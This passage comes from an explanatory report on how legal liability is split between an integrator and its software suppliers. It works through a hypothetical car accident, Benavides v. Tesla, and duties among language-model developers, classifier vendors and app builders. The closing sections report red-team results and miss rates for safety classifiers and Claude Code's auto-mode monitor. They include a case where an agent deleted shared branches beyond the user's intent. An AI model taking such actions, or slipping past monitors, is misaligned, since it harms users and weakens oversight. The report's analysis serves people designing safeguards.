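| Design defect, risk-utility test | A reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and the car was not reasonably safe without it | What M could have changed, at what cost, and whether the change would have prevented the accident |
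| Failure to warn | An inadequate warning caused the injury | What R and L told M about the meaning of "approved", and what M told the car's owner |
| Negligence | A company's carelessness caused the injury | Who knew about near misses, when they knew, and what they did |

### Two tests for a defective design

Florida plaintiffs may use either or both tests for design defects, according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a case against Tesla. Other states prefer one test or combine them.

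Under the consumer-expectations test, as under the EU directive, the cyclist can win against M without showing which layer failed. But Florida law still requires the cyclist to offer expert testimony to prove a design defect. ClickClaims' *Driver fails to back up claim that Tesla touchscreen defect caused accident* (2026) describes a woman who claimed that a faulty touchscreen had made her lose control of her Tesla. A federal judge in New York dismissed her case because she offered no expert testimony.

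For the risk-utility test, the cyclist's expert has to propose a better design. M could have told R to raise its limit to 2.5 metres, told L to retrain its component to wait behind bicycles near potholes, or added a veto after L's pick. The following figures are invented and assume that M sells 50,000 cars, which would cause 20 accidents like this one over the cars' lifetimes, and that each accident would cost $900,000.

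| Alternative design | Cost of the change | Accidents prevented | Harm avoided | Cost of extra waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 2.5 metres | $0.1m | 18 | $16.2m | $15m | $1.1m |
| Retrained chooser | $4m | 14 | $12.6m | $1m | $7.6m |
| Added veto | $6m | 17 | $15.3m | $2m | $7.3m |

The stricter limit costs almost nothing to program, but it would also make the cars wait behind bicycles on smooth roads. If the cost of waiting were 10% higher than estimated, the limit would have no net benefit.

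Retraining has the highest net benefit in the table but would be the hardest to prove. The expert would probably need L's training data, and would have to show that the retrained component had not become worse at something else. A veto is easier to demonstrate because the expert can add it to a simulation without changing R's or L's software. The veto would have to account for a possible swerve, or it would approve the overtake just as R's layer did. The cyclist needs only one reasonable alternative, so a good lawyer might choose the veto even though its net benefit is slightly lower.

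M could reply that a veto also creates dangers. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane can make a car brake for phantom threats and cause a rear-end collision. The table leaves out such crashes, and nine of them, at $900,000 each, would cancel the veto's benefit.

In Florida, a jury must judge the design by what engineers knew when M made the car, not when the accident happened. This would not help M much, since Waymo and GM already describe checks that come after the learned planner. All three alternatives would also change M's car, so M is liable whichever one the jury accepts.

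Many states let a jury infer a defect when a product fails in a way that would not normally happen without one. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded, and preserved a presumption of this general kind. Such an inference, like the EU's presumption for obvious malfunctions, is of little use when every component carried out an overtake as planned.

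### Warnings and carelessness

The warning that mattered was from R to M. If R had told M that "approved" meant only "legal", M might have added a check. A warning to the car's owner would not have protected the cyclist, because the owner was not driving. Florida courts often let bystanders sue over a manufacturer's failure to warn somebody else. The federal court cites a case in which a worker sued a paint manufacturer for not warning the painters at her workplace that mixing its paint could harm people nearby.

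R's best answer is that M already knew of the danger, because M had ordered a layer that enforced the traffic code's numerical limits. Florida law does not require a warning about a danger that is obvious or already known to the buyer. The cyclist's claim would be stronger if M had bought R's layer from a catalogue that called it a "safety filter".

As in Europe, negligence is the best claim against a supplier that did not disclose near misses in its tests, because negligence depends on what people did. Where state law allows it, the cyclist could also ask the court to treat the car as a negligent "computer driver".

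### When a component supplier is liable

M is liable for a defective car even if the fault began with a supplier. For R and L, many American courts follow the component parts doctrine. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets it out in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). A supplier is liable in either of two situations:

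- The component is defective in itself, and that defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

The limit exists because a supplier should not have to inspect a product it did not develop. In Zaza v. Marquess & Nell, a 1996 New Jersey case, a company built a metal tank to a customer's plans. The company did not install safety devices, which others on the project were responsible for, and scalding water from the tank burned a worker. The state's Supreme Court held that the company was not strictly liable.

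On the first branch, R's layer would be defective if it had a bug, but not for enforcing the limit M asked for. The cyclist could argue that any chooser that ignores potholes is defective, but L would reply that M had asked for one that relied on a vetted list. That reply would be weaker if L sold the component as a complete decision-maker for town streets.

The second branch can make a supplier liable even if its component isn't defective, which the EU directive doesn't do. Building a part to the customer's specification or giving technical advice is not enough on its own to create this liability. If R and L only delivered what M ordered, neither should be liable under this branch. R would be at greater risk if its engineers had helped M decide that the car needed no check after L's choice.

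Suppose L tunes its component to R's layer. M gives L 10,000 lists of paths that R's layer has approved, and L trains the component on them to make the fastest progress it can. The component learns that the quickest approved path often leaves a gap just above 1.5 metres, so it picks such paths more often. L has shaped its product to work with a particular rule layer in a particular car. A court could well call this substantial participation, and the tuning helped make the car dangerous. R would still avoid liability if it had no part in the tuning.

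The outcome would be different if L had tuned the component to stay well away from R's limit. L would still have participated in integrating the component, but the cyclist would struggle to show that the integration made the car defective.

This gives suppliers an incentive not to examine each other's components. L lowers its risk under the second branch by never looking at R's output, even though its engineers could discover there that R approves tight gaps beside potholes. Negligence law weakens this incentive somewhat, because a jury may think a careful supplier would have looked. M can also require joint testing in its contracts.

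### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on driving software divided the fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot was a Level 2 system, so McGee had to keep watching the road. It limited the car to 45 mph there, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo.

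According to the federal court's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it gave no warning about any of them and did not use its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut down about 1.65 seconds before the impact and displayed a visual alert. Tesla said the emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The parties also disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

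The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and that it did too little to keep them attentive. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months. Each one disabled Autopilot only until he put the car in park and back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts proposed a one-week lockout after three strikeouts.

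*Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation but let the jury decide the design and warning claims. Tesla had argued that everybody knows distracted driving is dangerous. The judge thought the relevant question was whether people knew that relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was dangerous, and the name "Autopilot" was part of the evidence that they might not.

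In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, so he will not pay the 67%, according to The Express Tribune (2025). The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

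Tesla has appealed. In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The Chamber of Commerce adds that Tesla might have avoided liability by offering no driver assistance, so holding it liable would discourage companies from introducing safety features. This objection is strongest on emergency braking, because the plaintiffs' experts did not point to a 2019 car that would have stopped. It is weaker on where drivers could use Autopilot, because the plaintiffs had evidence that Cadillac's Super Cruise system already did not work outside its intended roads. The plaintiffs also argued that Autopilot made drivers less attentive and so created part of the danger.

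The size of the punitive award is also disputed. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the cap is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, it is about $128 million, and Tesla's total bill falls from $243 million to about $170 million. If it is based on the full $129 million, as the judge decided, the cap is $387 million and the award stands. Electrek reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least apply the lower cap. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and there is no sign of a ruling as of early December 2026.

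The case shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer liable even when someone else was mostly to blame. But the 67–33 split is a poor guide for M, R and L, because jurors do not have to explain their percentages and these jurors were comparing a person's carelessness with a company's design.

The case also did not require anybody to divide responsibility between software layers. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, could not tell whether the emergency braking had failed by itself or Autopilot had suppressed it, because outsiders could not see how the systems depended on each other. The plaintiffs could still win because they had other evidence of defects and Tesla was responsible for both systems. If R had supplied the braking and L had supplied Autopilot, that uncertainty could have defeated a claim against either supplier.

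### Who pays when another party cannot

States differ on whether a defendant pays only its own share of the damages. Suppose an illegally parked van had left the cyclist less room, and a jury put 40% of the fault on M and 60% on the van's driver, who had no money or insurance. The $900,000 in damages includes $603,000 for economic losses, such as care, lost earnings and the bicycle, and $297,000 for pain and suffering.

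| State | General rule | What M pays |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Each defendant pays its own share | $360,000 |
| Texas | A defendant pays everything only if it is more than 50% responsible | $360,000 |
| California | Full liability for economic losses, own share of the rest | $721,800 |
| Massachusetts | Joint and several liability | $900,000 |

Joint and several liability means that the injured person can claim the full sum from any liable party. In California, M would be liable for the $603,000 plus 40% of the $297,000, a total of $721,800. In Texas, M's liability would rise to $900,000 if the jury raised M's share from 40% to 51%.

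Courts can treat a supplier's fault differently from an unrelated party's. In Wimberly v. Derby Cycle (1997), a California appeals court held that a company strictly liable for a defective bicycle could not reduce the damages it owed by blaming the supplier of the defective part. In California, M would probably face the same rule if it blamed R or L for a defect in the car.

The injured person's own fault can also reduce or bar recovery. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that a driver who was 67% responsible would collect nothing in most states. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's fault reduced what Tesla owed them but did not defeat their claims. If a jury found the cyclist 20% at fault for swerving without looking, the cyclist could recover at most $720,000 in Florida.

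### Whether software is a product

In a claim against M, the product is the car, and a jury can find the car defective because of its software. It is less clear whether R and L supply a product if they only send M code over a network. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as tangible property, but includes other things that people distribute and use in a similar way. Courts have not settled how this applies to software. Some treat an app as a service or look at each feature separately, while in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app. If a court decided that L's component was not a product, the cyclist could still sue L for negligence.

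The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle much of this by treating AI systems as products and creating a federal claim for harm from defective ones. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. L could not argue that its component chose the overtake by itself, but it could still argue that M's instructions caused the accident, because the law allows other defences about causation and shared fault.

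Some Florida legislators, by contrast, want to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driver-assistance systems. Senate Bill 1616 would have done so, but it stalled in committee in March 2026, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). Its sponsor could introduce it again.

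## Splitting the loss between integrator and suppliers

The injured cyclist gets paid first, and then the companies settle among themselves who bears the loss. A company that has paid the cyclist can try to recover part of the money from the others, a claim lawyers call contribution or recourse. The cyclist takes no part in this dispute and does not have to wait for it to end. It may last much longer than the cyclist's own claim because the companies have to establish which layer failed and why.

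In the accident as it happened, M could recover little. Article 14 of the EU directive covers recourse against companies that are also liable to the victim, and both R and L could avoid liability by presenting M's instructions. Suppose instead that M had asked both suppliers to allow for swerving cyclists, but a bug made R's layer keep using the 1.5-metre limit, L's component had learned to ignore potholes, and M skipped the joint test that would have caught both mistakes. All three companies would then be liable for the same €900,000.

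### Article 12 and small software suppliers

Article 12 makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable, though the cyclist can collect the money only once. It leaves each company's share to national law.

The German government's bill to implement the directive, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), makes the shares depend on the circumstances, especially who mainly caused the damage. The government expects this to put the loss on the manufacturer best able to avoid the defect. Since R's approval and L's choice both caused the accident, a court will probably have to ask who could have prevented it.

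Article 12 also bars M from recourse against R for defective software if M waived that right by contract and R was a small enterprise or microenterprise when it put the software on the market. EU rules define a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. Partner and linked companies count toward these limits, so a 20-person subsidiary of a large group would not normally qualify. R keeps its protection if it grows later, but it is less clear whether that protection covers a new version released once R is much larger.

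The aim is to support innovation by small software companies. The European Parliament and Council point out that M is liable for the whole product anyway, and that companies in some countries already make such agreements.

Covington reports that the German and Slovak drafts leave this rule out. The German government considers it unnecessary because companies can already waive claims against each other, as long as the victim's position stays the same. On that view, M could also waive recourse against a large supplier, a case Article 12 does not mention.

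The German parliament's legal affairs committee issued a recommendation on the bill before parliament passed it, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Committees can change a bill, so companies should check the enacted wording. A waiver should hold in Germany either way because it rests on general contract law. Covington gives no similar explanation for the omission of the special rule in Slovakia, so a small supplier should check the final Slovak law and whether a waiver is valid without that rule.

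### Dividing the €900,000

Suppose M pays the cyclist, and a court then sets shares of 50% for M, 30% for L and 20% for R. M recovers €270,000 from L and €180,000 from R, and bears €450,000 itself. If R is small and M has waived recourse against it, M cannot recover the €180,000 and bears €630,000.

The result also changes if L is insolvent and pays nothing. Under the general German rule on joint debtors, which the bill applies, the others share what one of them cannot pay. M and R would divide L's €270,000 in the ratio of their own shares, 5 to 2. In a country without such a rule, M might have to cover all of it, for a total of €720,000.

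| Situation | M bears | L bears | R bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the share the court set | €450,000 | €270,000 | €180,000 |
| R is small, and M waived recourse | €630,000 | €270,000 | €0 |
| L is insolvent (German rule) | €642,857 | €0 | €257,143 |
| L is insolvent, and M waived recourse against R | €900,000 | €0 | €0 |
| M is insolvent, and R pays the cyclist (German rule) | €0 | €540,000 | €360,000 |

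A waiver stops M from claiming against R, but the cyclist can still sue R for the full €900,000. R could then recover €450,000 from M and €270,000 from L, but Article 12 does not require M to refund R's own €180,000. To cover that share, R also needs an indemnity, a promise by M to reimburse whatever R has to pay, though this gives R little protection if M is insolvent.

M may also have a claim against the town, which is outside the supply chain. The town's failure to repair the pothole does not reduce what M owes the cyclist, but the German government notes that this rule does not govern recourse among liable parties. If national law made the town liable too, M could seek a contribution from it.

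If every liable company is insolvent, the cyclist may get nothing under the directive. Member states may use compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money, but they do not have to.

### What the contracts have to settle

Companies can agree on their shares before anyone is hurt. The German bill's test for dividing the loss applies only where nothing else has been agreed or laid down. Such agreements bind M, R and L but not the cyclist. The following terms would prevent most of the likely disputes:

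| Term | Example | Dispute if the term is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Specification of the option set | "Approved" means lawful, and safe if a cyclist moves up to 2 metres sideways | R says it promised only legality, and L says it relied on safety |
| Warranties on assumptions | M promises R that the car starts braking within 0.5 seconds | The car takes 0.8 seconds, and M and R each say the other should have checked |
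| Rights to logs | L keeps every released version for ten years and replays accidents for M | L has deleted the version, and M cannot prove what it did |
| Retraining and rule changes | Each supplier gives 60 days' notice and takes part in a joint test | L retrains its component to suit R's old limit, R changes the limit, and each blames the other's update |
| Indemnities | L reimburses M if an accident happens because L's component breaks its specification | The companies argue over percentages for years, and a court decides |
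| Caps | L pays M at most €200,000 per accident | L says it never agreed to risk its whole business for a €50,000 licence fee |
| Insurance | R and L each keep €5 million of cover for software faults | L's share is clear, but L cannot pay it |

The specification matters most because several other terms depend on it. In the original accident, M asked L for the quickest comfortable path and L supplied it, so an indemnity for breaching the specification would have paid M nothing, however generous its wording.

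M could also require both suppliers to report near misses in their tests. L would then have breached its contract by not telling M about swerving cyclists, and M could claim damages even if L had a complete defence to the cyclist's claim under the directive.

Caps and indemnities have to be consistent with each other. With the cap in the table, M would recover only €200,000 of L's €270,000 share and bear €520,000. If the contract does not say whether the cap also covers the share a court sets, the companies will probably argue about that too.

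The insurance term should specify more than the amount of cover. FinanzNachrichten's *Makler müssen jetzt handeln* (2026), a notice for insurance brokers, warns that the new German law could leave gaps in businesses' existing cover. M should therefore ask to see the suppliers' policies and check whether they cover injuries caused by software.

### Who can prevent the accident most cheaply

Placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider gives that company a reason to prevent the harm, but the principle is harder to apply when several companies can reduce the same risk. In *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022) distinguish cases where one company's care can replace another's from cases where both must be careful.

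Suppose that without any change there is a 50% chance of one €900,000 accident, and that either supplier could reduce it to 10%. R could do this for €100,000 by making its layer allow for swerves, and L could do it for €250,000 by retraining its component. Either change would reduce expected damage by €360,000, so R should make its change, which costs less. But if R expects to bear 20% of the loss, the change saves it only €72,000, so it does nothing. L, if it expects to bear 30%, would save €108,000, which is also less than its cost.

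If M bears the whole loss, the change saves it the full €360,000, so it can pay R €100,000 to make it. Buiten and colleagues explain that the law can make one party liable in advance, even if another could prevent the harm more cheaply, as long as the two can bargain effectively. To strike that bargain, M has to know that R could write the better rule.

Now suppose both suppliers have to act. R's layer must mark approved paths that pass close to a pothole, and L's component must learn to use the marks. Each change costs €80,000 and is useless without the other, but together they save the same €360,000. If R and L each bore half the loss, each would save €180,000, but only if both made their changes. Neither will spend the €80,000 if it doubts that the other will. Buiten and colleagues suggest holding a company fully liable if it cannot prove in court that it made the necessary effort. The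 joint test in M's contracts could provide that proof.

Buiten and colleagues also argue that if companies can choose how much effort to make, splitting the loss leads them to do too little, even when both companies' efforts are essential. Their calculation for equal partners appears to leave out one company's costs. Suppose another week of joint testing costs R and L €10,000 each. If they split the loss equally, each gains from the test when it reduces their combined loss by more than €20,000, which is also when the test is worth its combined cost.

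Splitting the loss discourages worthwhile precautions when one company's effort is useful by itself. Suppose L could spend €10,000 on tests that would reduce the loss by €15,000. If L bore only half the loss, the tests would save it €7,500, so it would skip them.

One remedy is to make each careless company pay for the full extra risk. In an example by Buiten and colleagues, carelessness by either of two companies raises the chance of an accident from 3% to 5%, so 40% of the risk comes from carelessness. If both were careless, each would pay 40% of the damage, or €360,000 in the cyclist's case. But a court would have to know the chance of an accident both with and without carelessness, and Buiten and colleagues accept that it usually will not.

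When R's rules and L's component can both be improved but only M sees how they work together, these arguments favour placing the loss on M first. R does not know which approved paths L's component tends to pick, and L does not know how R checks them. M can find out whether one or both need to change, compare the prices and organise the work. It should then use indemnities to pass back losses from faults that only a supplier could have found, such as a bug in R's code or poor data in L's training set. Without indemnities, L would have less reason to take care in work that M cannot inspect.

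### Where the argument is weaker

All of this assumes that M can bargain. If M is a start-up and L is a very large company that offers everyone the same sealed component on fixed terms, M may get neither logs nor notice of retraining. M then can't fully see both layers, even though it is the integrator. This is a good reason to require suppliers by law to share safety information, but a weaker reason to move the whole loss to L, which still knows nothing about R's rules.

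The calculation also changes when a supplier has many customers. If R sells its layer to five carmakers and bears 20% of the loss in each case, the €100,000 change saves R €72,000 per carmaker, or €360,000 in total, so R will make it without being asked. If all five carmakers have waived recourse, R loses most of that incentive, and each carmaker may wait for another to pay for the change. The rule that protects small software companies can therefore make their software less safe, unless the carmakers check it more carefully.

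Liability also has less effect on a company with few assets. If M has only €300,000, a €900,000 accident can cost it at most €300,000, so a change that cuts the risk from 50% to 10% saves M €120,000 instead of €360,000. Buiten and colleagues add that strict liability may bankrupt start-ups or discourage people from founding them, even when their products would be safer than what people use now. Compulsory insurance would protect the cyclist and help such companies survive, but it would weaken their incentive to prevent accidents. An insurer could restore some of that incentive by charging M a lower premium if M can show the results of a joint test.

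## Assigning duties in language model systems with classifiers

Companies that build products on language models have to divide duties much as M, R and L do. Suppose company B, the integrator, sells a chat assistant. It rents the language model from company D, which developed it, and buys a classifier from company C. If the assistant gives somebody dangerous advice, C can point out that D's model wrote it, and D can reply that C's classifier let it through.

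### Four ways to combine a classifier and a model

A classifier can check the user's request, the model's answer or both. Some systems instead have the model write several drafts and use a second learned component, a scorer, to pick one. An agent, a model that acts as well as writes, chooses among tool calls, which are instructions to other software, such as a command to delete a file. Written permission rules determine which calls the agent may make.

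| Arrangement | What approves | What chooses | Nearest match in driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on inputs | A classifier reads the request | The model writes any answer it likes | A check that the car is within its permitted conditions before it drives itself |
| Classifier on outputs | A classifier reads the answer | The model has already chosen | Doer/checker |
| Scorer | A filter removes unacceptable drafts | The scorer picks one of the rest | M's car |
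| Agent with permission rules | Written rules allow or forbid each tool call | The model picks the next call | M's car, except that the agent proposes one action at a time |

A failure by the scorer most resembles the cyclist's accident. Suppose the model drafts four answers to a question about a painkiller, and the filter removes one because it mentions an illegal drug. Of the remaining three, one tells the user to ask a pharmacist and another confidently gives the wrong dose. A scorer that learned which answers people like may pick the one with the wrong dose, treating every draft that passed the filter as safe even though the filter checked only for banned subjects.

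Agents can go wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work in a software project. The agent looked for matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule that lets the agent delete branches would approve this command, as R's layer approved the overtake.

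### Error rates and thresholds

R can guarantee that its layer rejects every measured gap under 1.5 metres, but C's classifier learned from examples what harmful text looks like, so C cannot guarantee that no harmful text gets through. C can only state how often the classifier misses harmful conversations and how often it blocks harmless ones.

Suppose B's assistant has a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. The classifier blocks 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest, so it misses five harmful conversations and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of the conversations it blocks are harmful, even though its error rates sound low.

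The classifier gives each conversation a score, and the system blocks those above a threshold. With a lower threshold, it might catch 99% of harmful conversations but wrongly block 2% of the others:

| Threshold | Harmful, stopped | Harmful, let through | Harmless, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 5 | About 5,000 |
| Lower | 99 | 1 | About 20,000 |

The lower threshold stops four more harmful conversations but also about 15,000 more harmless ones, or 3,750 for each harmful one. That would not be worthwhile if the harm were a rude joke, but it probably would be if the harm were help with a biological weapon. As with the braking values in RSS, somebody has to set the threshold by judging how much risk is acceptable.

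C can measure the error rates at each threshold, so it should sign for those figures. C doesn't know who uses B's assistant or how a wrong refusal affects them, so B should choose the threshold and sign for that choice. In practice, B may keep C's default setting without anyone deciding whether it suits B's users.

B has a reason to set the threshold too high if it alone makes the choice. The 5,000 people with harmless requests are B's customers and may complain or leave, while the victims of a harmful conversation may be strangers. For the most severe harms, D should therefore set a minimum level of protection that B cannot weaken, and sign for it.

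C's 95% figure is also hard to check after the product goes on sale, because only about one in 199,000 of the conversations that get through is harmful. If B's staff read 10,000 of them at random, they would have about a 5% chance of finding a harmful one. The figure has to come mainly from tests, so C also needs to disclose what it tested.

### How well deployed classifiers perform

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. At that rate, the system would refuse an extra 3,800 conversations in a million.

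*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. A probe, which is a very small classifier, monitors the language model's internal signals as the model writes. It sends suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of the total, to a separate classifier that reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe's.

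Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a serious failure whenever one approach worked on more than five of them:

| System | Computing cost compared with the older design | Serious failures per million test queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
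| One classifier for request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers, cheap one first | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system saves an impressive amount of computation, but its gain in protection is less certain. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. If the system were no better than the older design, they would still find at most one about 12% of the time. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on which system is used for comparison. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is much lower than the 0.38% reported in 2025, but only slightly lower than the 0.073% listed in the table for the older design, and it is higher than the rates for the two intermediate systems.

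Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic give no catch rate for live traffic. In most of their tests, they first decided how many refusals to accept, setting the threshold so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. They then measured how well it resisted attack, so the catch rate depended on the refusal rate they had chosen.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code, combines written rules with a learned classifier. The rules immediately allow edits to files inside the user's project and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. The classifier judges most other actions, including commands that could delete data or send it elsewhere. Its fast first stage tends to block actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags.

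The second stage involves a trade-off much like the one in the threshold example. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

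Other tests give very different results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later study with 1,053 dangerous commands and an exercise in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test by other researchers, with 128 scenarios that varied in how risky the task was and how much the agent might affect.

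| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study | 11% |
| Apollo Research's attacks, after Anthropic had improved the classifier | 7% |
| Stress test reported by besthub.dev | 81% |

The besthub.dev page is a second-hand account, so its figure deserves less weight. These results can all be correct, because the tests contained different actions and some used different versions of the software. A contract term of "at most 10% misses" that doesn't name the test would therefore give B very little protection.

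The stress test also suggests that some of the failures came from the rules. The miss rate was 70.3% among actions that the classifier was supposed to judge, compared with 81% overall. Dangerous actions that the rules let through without a check must have raised the overall rate, and improving the classifier would not have stopped them.

Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had permitted the action. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. M's suppliers had a similar misunderstanding about what "approved" covered.

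### Guardrails as safety evidence

People in the industry often call such classifiers guardrails. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024) asks whether that idea is too simple, and draws on safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Engineers can calculate what a roadside barrier at a known bend will stop, but how well a classifier works depends on what people send it. Blocking a request also doesn't show that the rest of the product is safe.

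*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by York researchers including McDermid and Ryan, proposes a wider safety case that covers the whole system, whether its AI does one narrow job or is a general-purpose model. For B, this would mean starting with the people who could be hurt and working back to the model, classifier, permission rules and staff. The classifier's catch rate would support one claim in that safety case.

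Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They accept that people can get past safeguards and ask how much effort it takes. A developer measures this effort with testers, then uses the result in a model to estimate how many people the safeguards will deter. Suppose 200 people a year would misuse an unprotected assistant, getting past its safeguards takes 30 hours, and only one in 20 would keep trying that long. The safeguards would then reduce the number to ten. The developer can update the estimate when new evidence shows that the safeguards have weakened.

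This method turns a test result into evidence about harm, as the York researchers' objection requires. Its weak point is the estimate of who gives up, because paid testers may not behave like people with a serious plan. It also fits deliberate misuse better than an agent's mistakes, since software doesn't get tired. If an agent tried three equally dangerous commands, each with an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Anthropic tells the agent to look for a safer route after a block, and hands control to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

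Independence between safeguards matters here too, because a common cause can make them fail together. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent of each other than those of two separate classifiers, although all of them learned from the same kind of data. That is good evidence for using both, but it doesn't justify multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both will miss.

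### Dividing the duties

The following division uses the same principle as M's map, that a company answers first for what it promised and could control:

| Party | Main duties | When it answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (D) | Test the model, disclose known weaknesses and give notice of updates | The model fails in a way that D said it would not |
| Classifier supplier (C) | State both error rates, the tests behind them and the harms the classifier does not cover | The classifier does much worse than promised on similar traffic |
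| Application builder (B) | Choose the threshold, test the parts together, keep logs and decide what happens after a block | Each part works as promised, but the combination or setting is unsuitable |
| User | Follow the terms, and check important actions where a proper check is possible | The user deliberately gets round a safeguard or approves a danger that the product explained clearly |

One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic develops the model, the classifier and the application in Claude Code, so it cannot hold an outside supplier responsible for any of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in a report that classifiers and user monitoring may also be relevant to companies that configure AI systems for their own customers. B therefore still needs to consider its own safeguards, even when D has them.

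A probe is harder to buy from an outside supplier than an ordinary classifier. It needs access to the signals inside D's model, and if D replaces the model, somebody has to train and test the probe again. D is usually the only company that can train and test a probe for a model it rents out.

The user's duty needs the most care, because people can easily be given a task they cannot do well. Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they receive, according to Anthropic. In the study, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful, stopping about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

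The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is only suggestive, because a model graded the severity of the harm and people may choose different modes for different work.

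Lee and colleagues note that developers often argue for an AI system's safety by comparing it with whatever people used before. Anthropic argues for auto mode this way, showing that the classifier is better than a person who clicks "approve" out of habit, which is a low standard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A user who has clicked "approve" 50 times can easily become a liability sink. If D knows that people approve nearly everything, it should not treat a click as proof that somebody checked. Auto mode replaces most of these clicks with a classifier's approvals. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, told InfoQ (2026) that "the AI is now the approver, not just the actor". The company that supplies the classifier should therefore answer for its approvals.

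Customers may still accept final responsibility. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one customer says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." That is reasonable for a company with engineers who can restrict the agent's access before auto mode makes any decision, but less so for one person using the default settings. OpenAI also leaves a decision to the user when its monitor pauses a long session. The user can examine the agent's work and let it continue, but can do this properly only if the alert explains what the monitor found.

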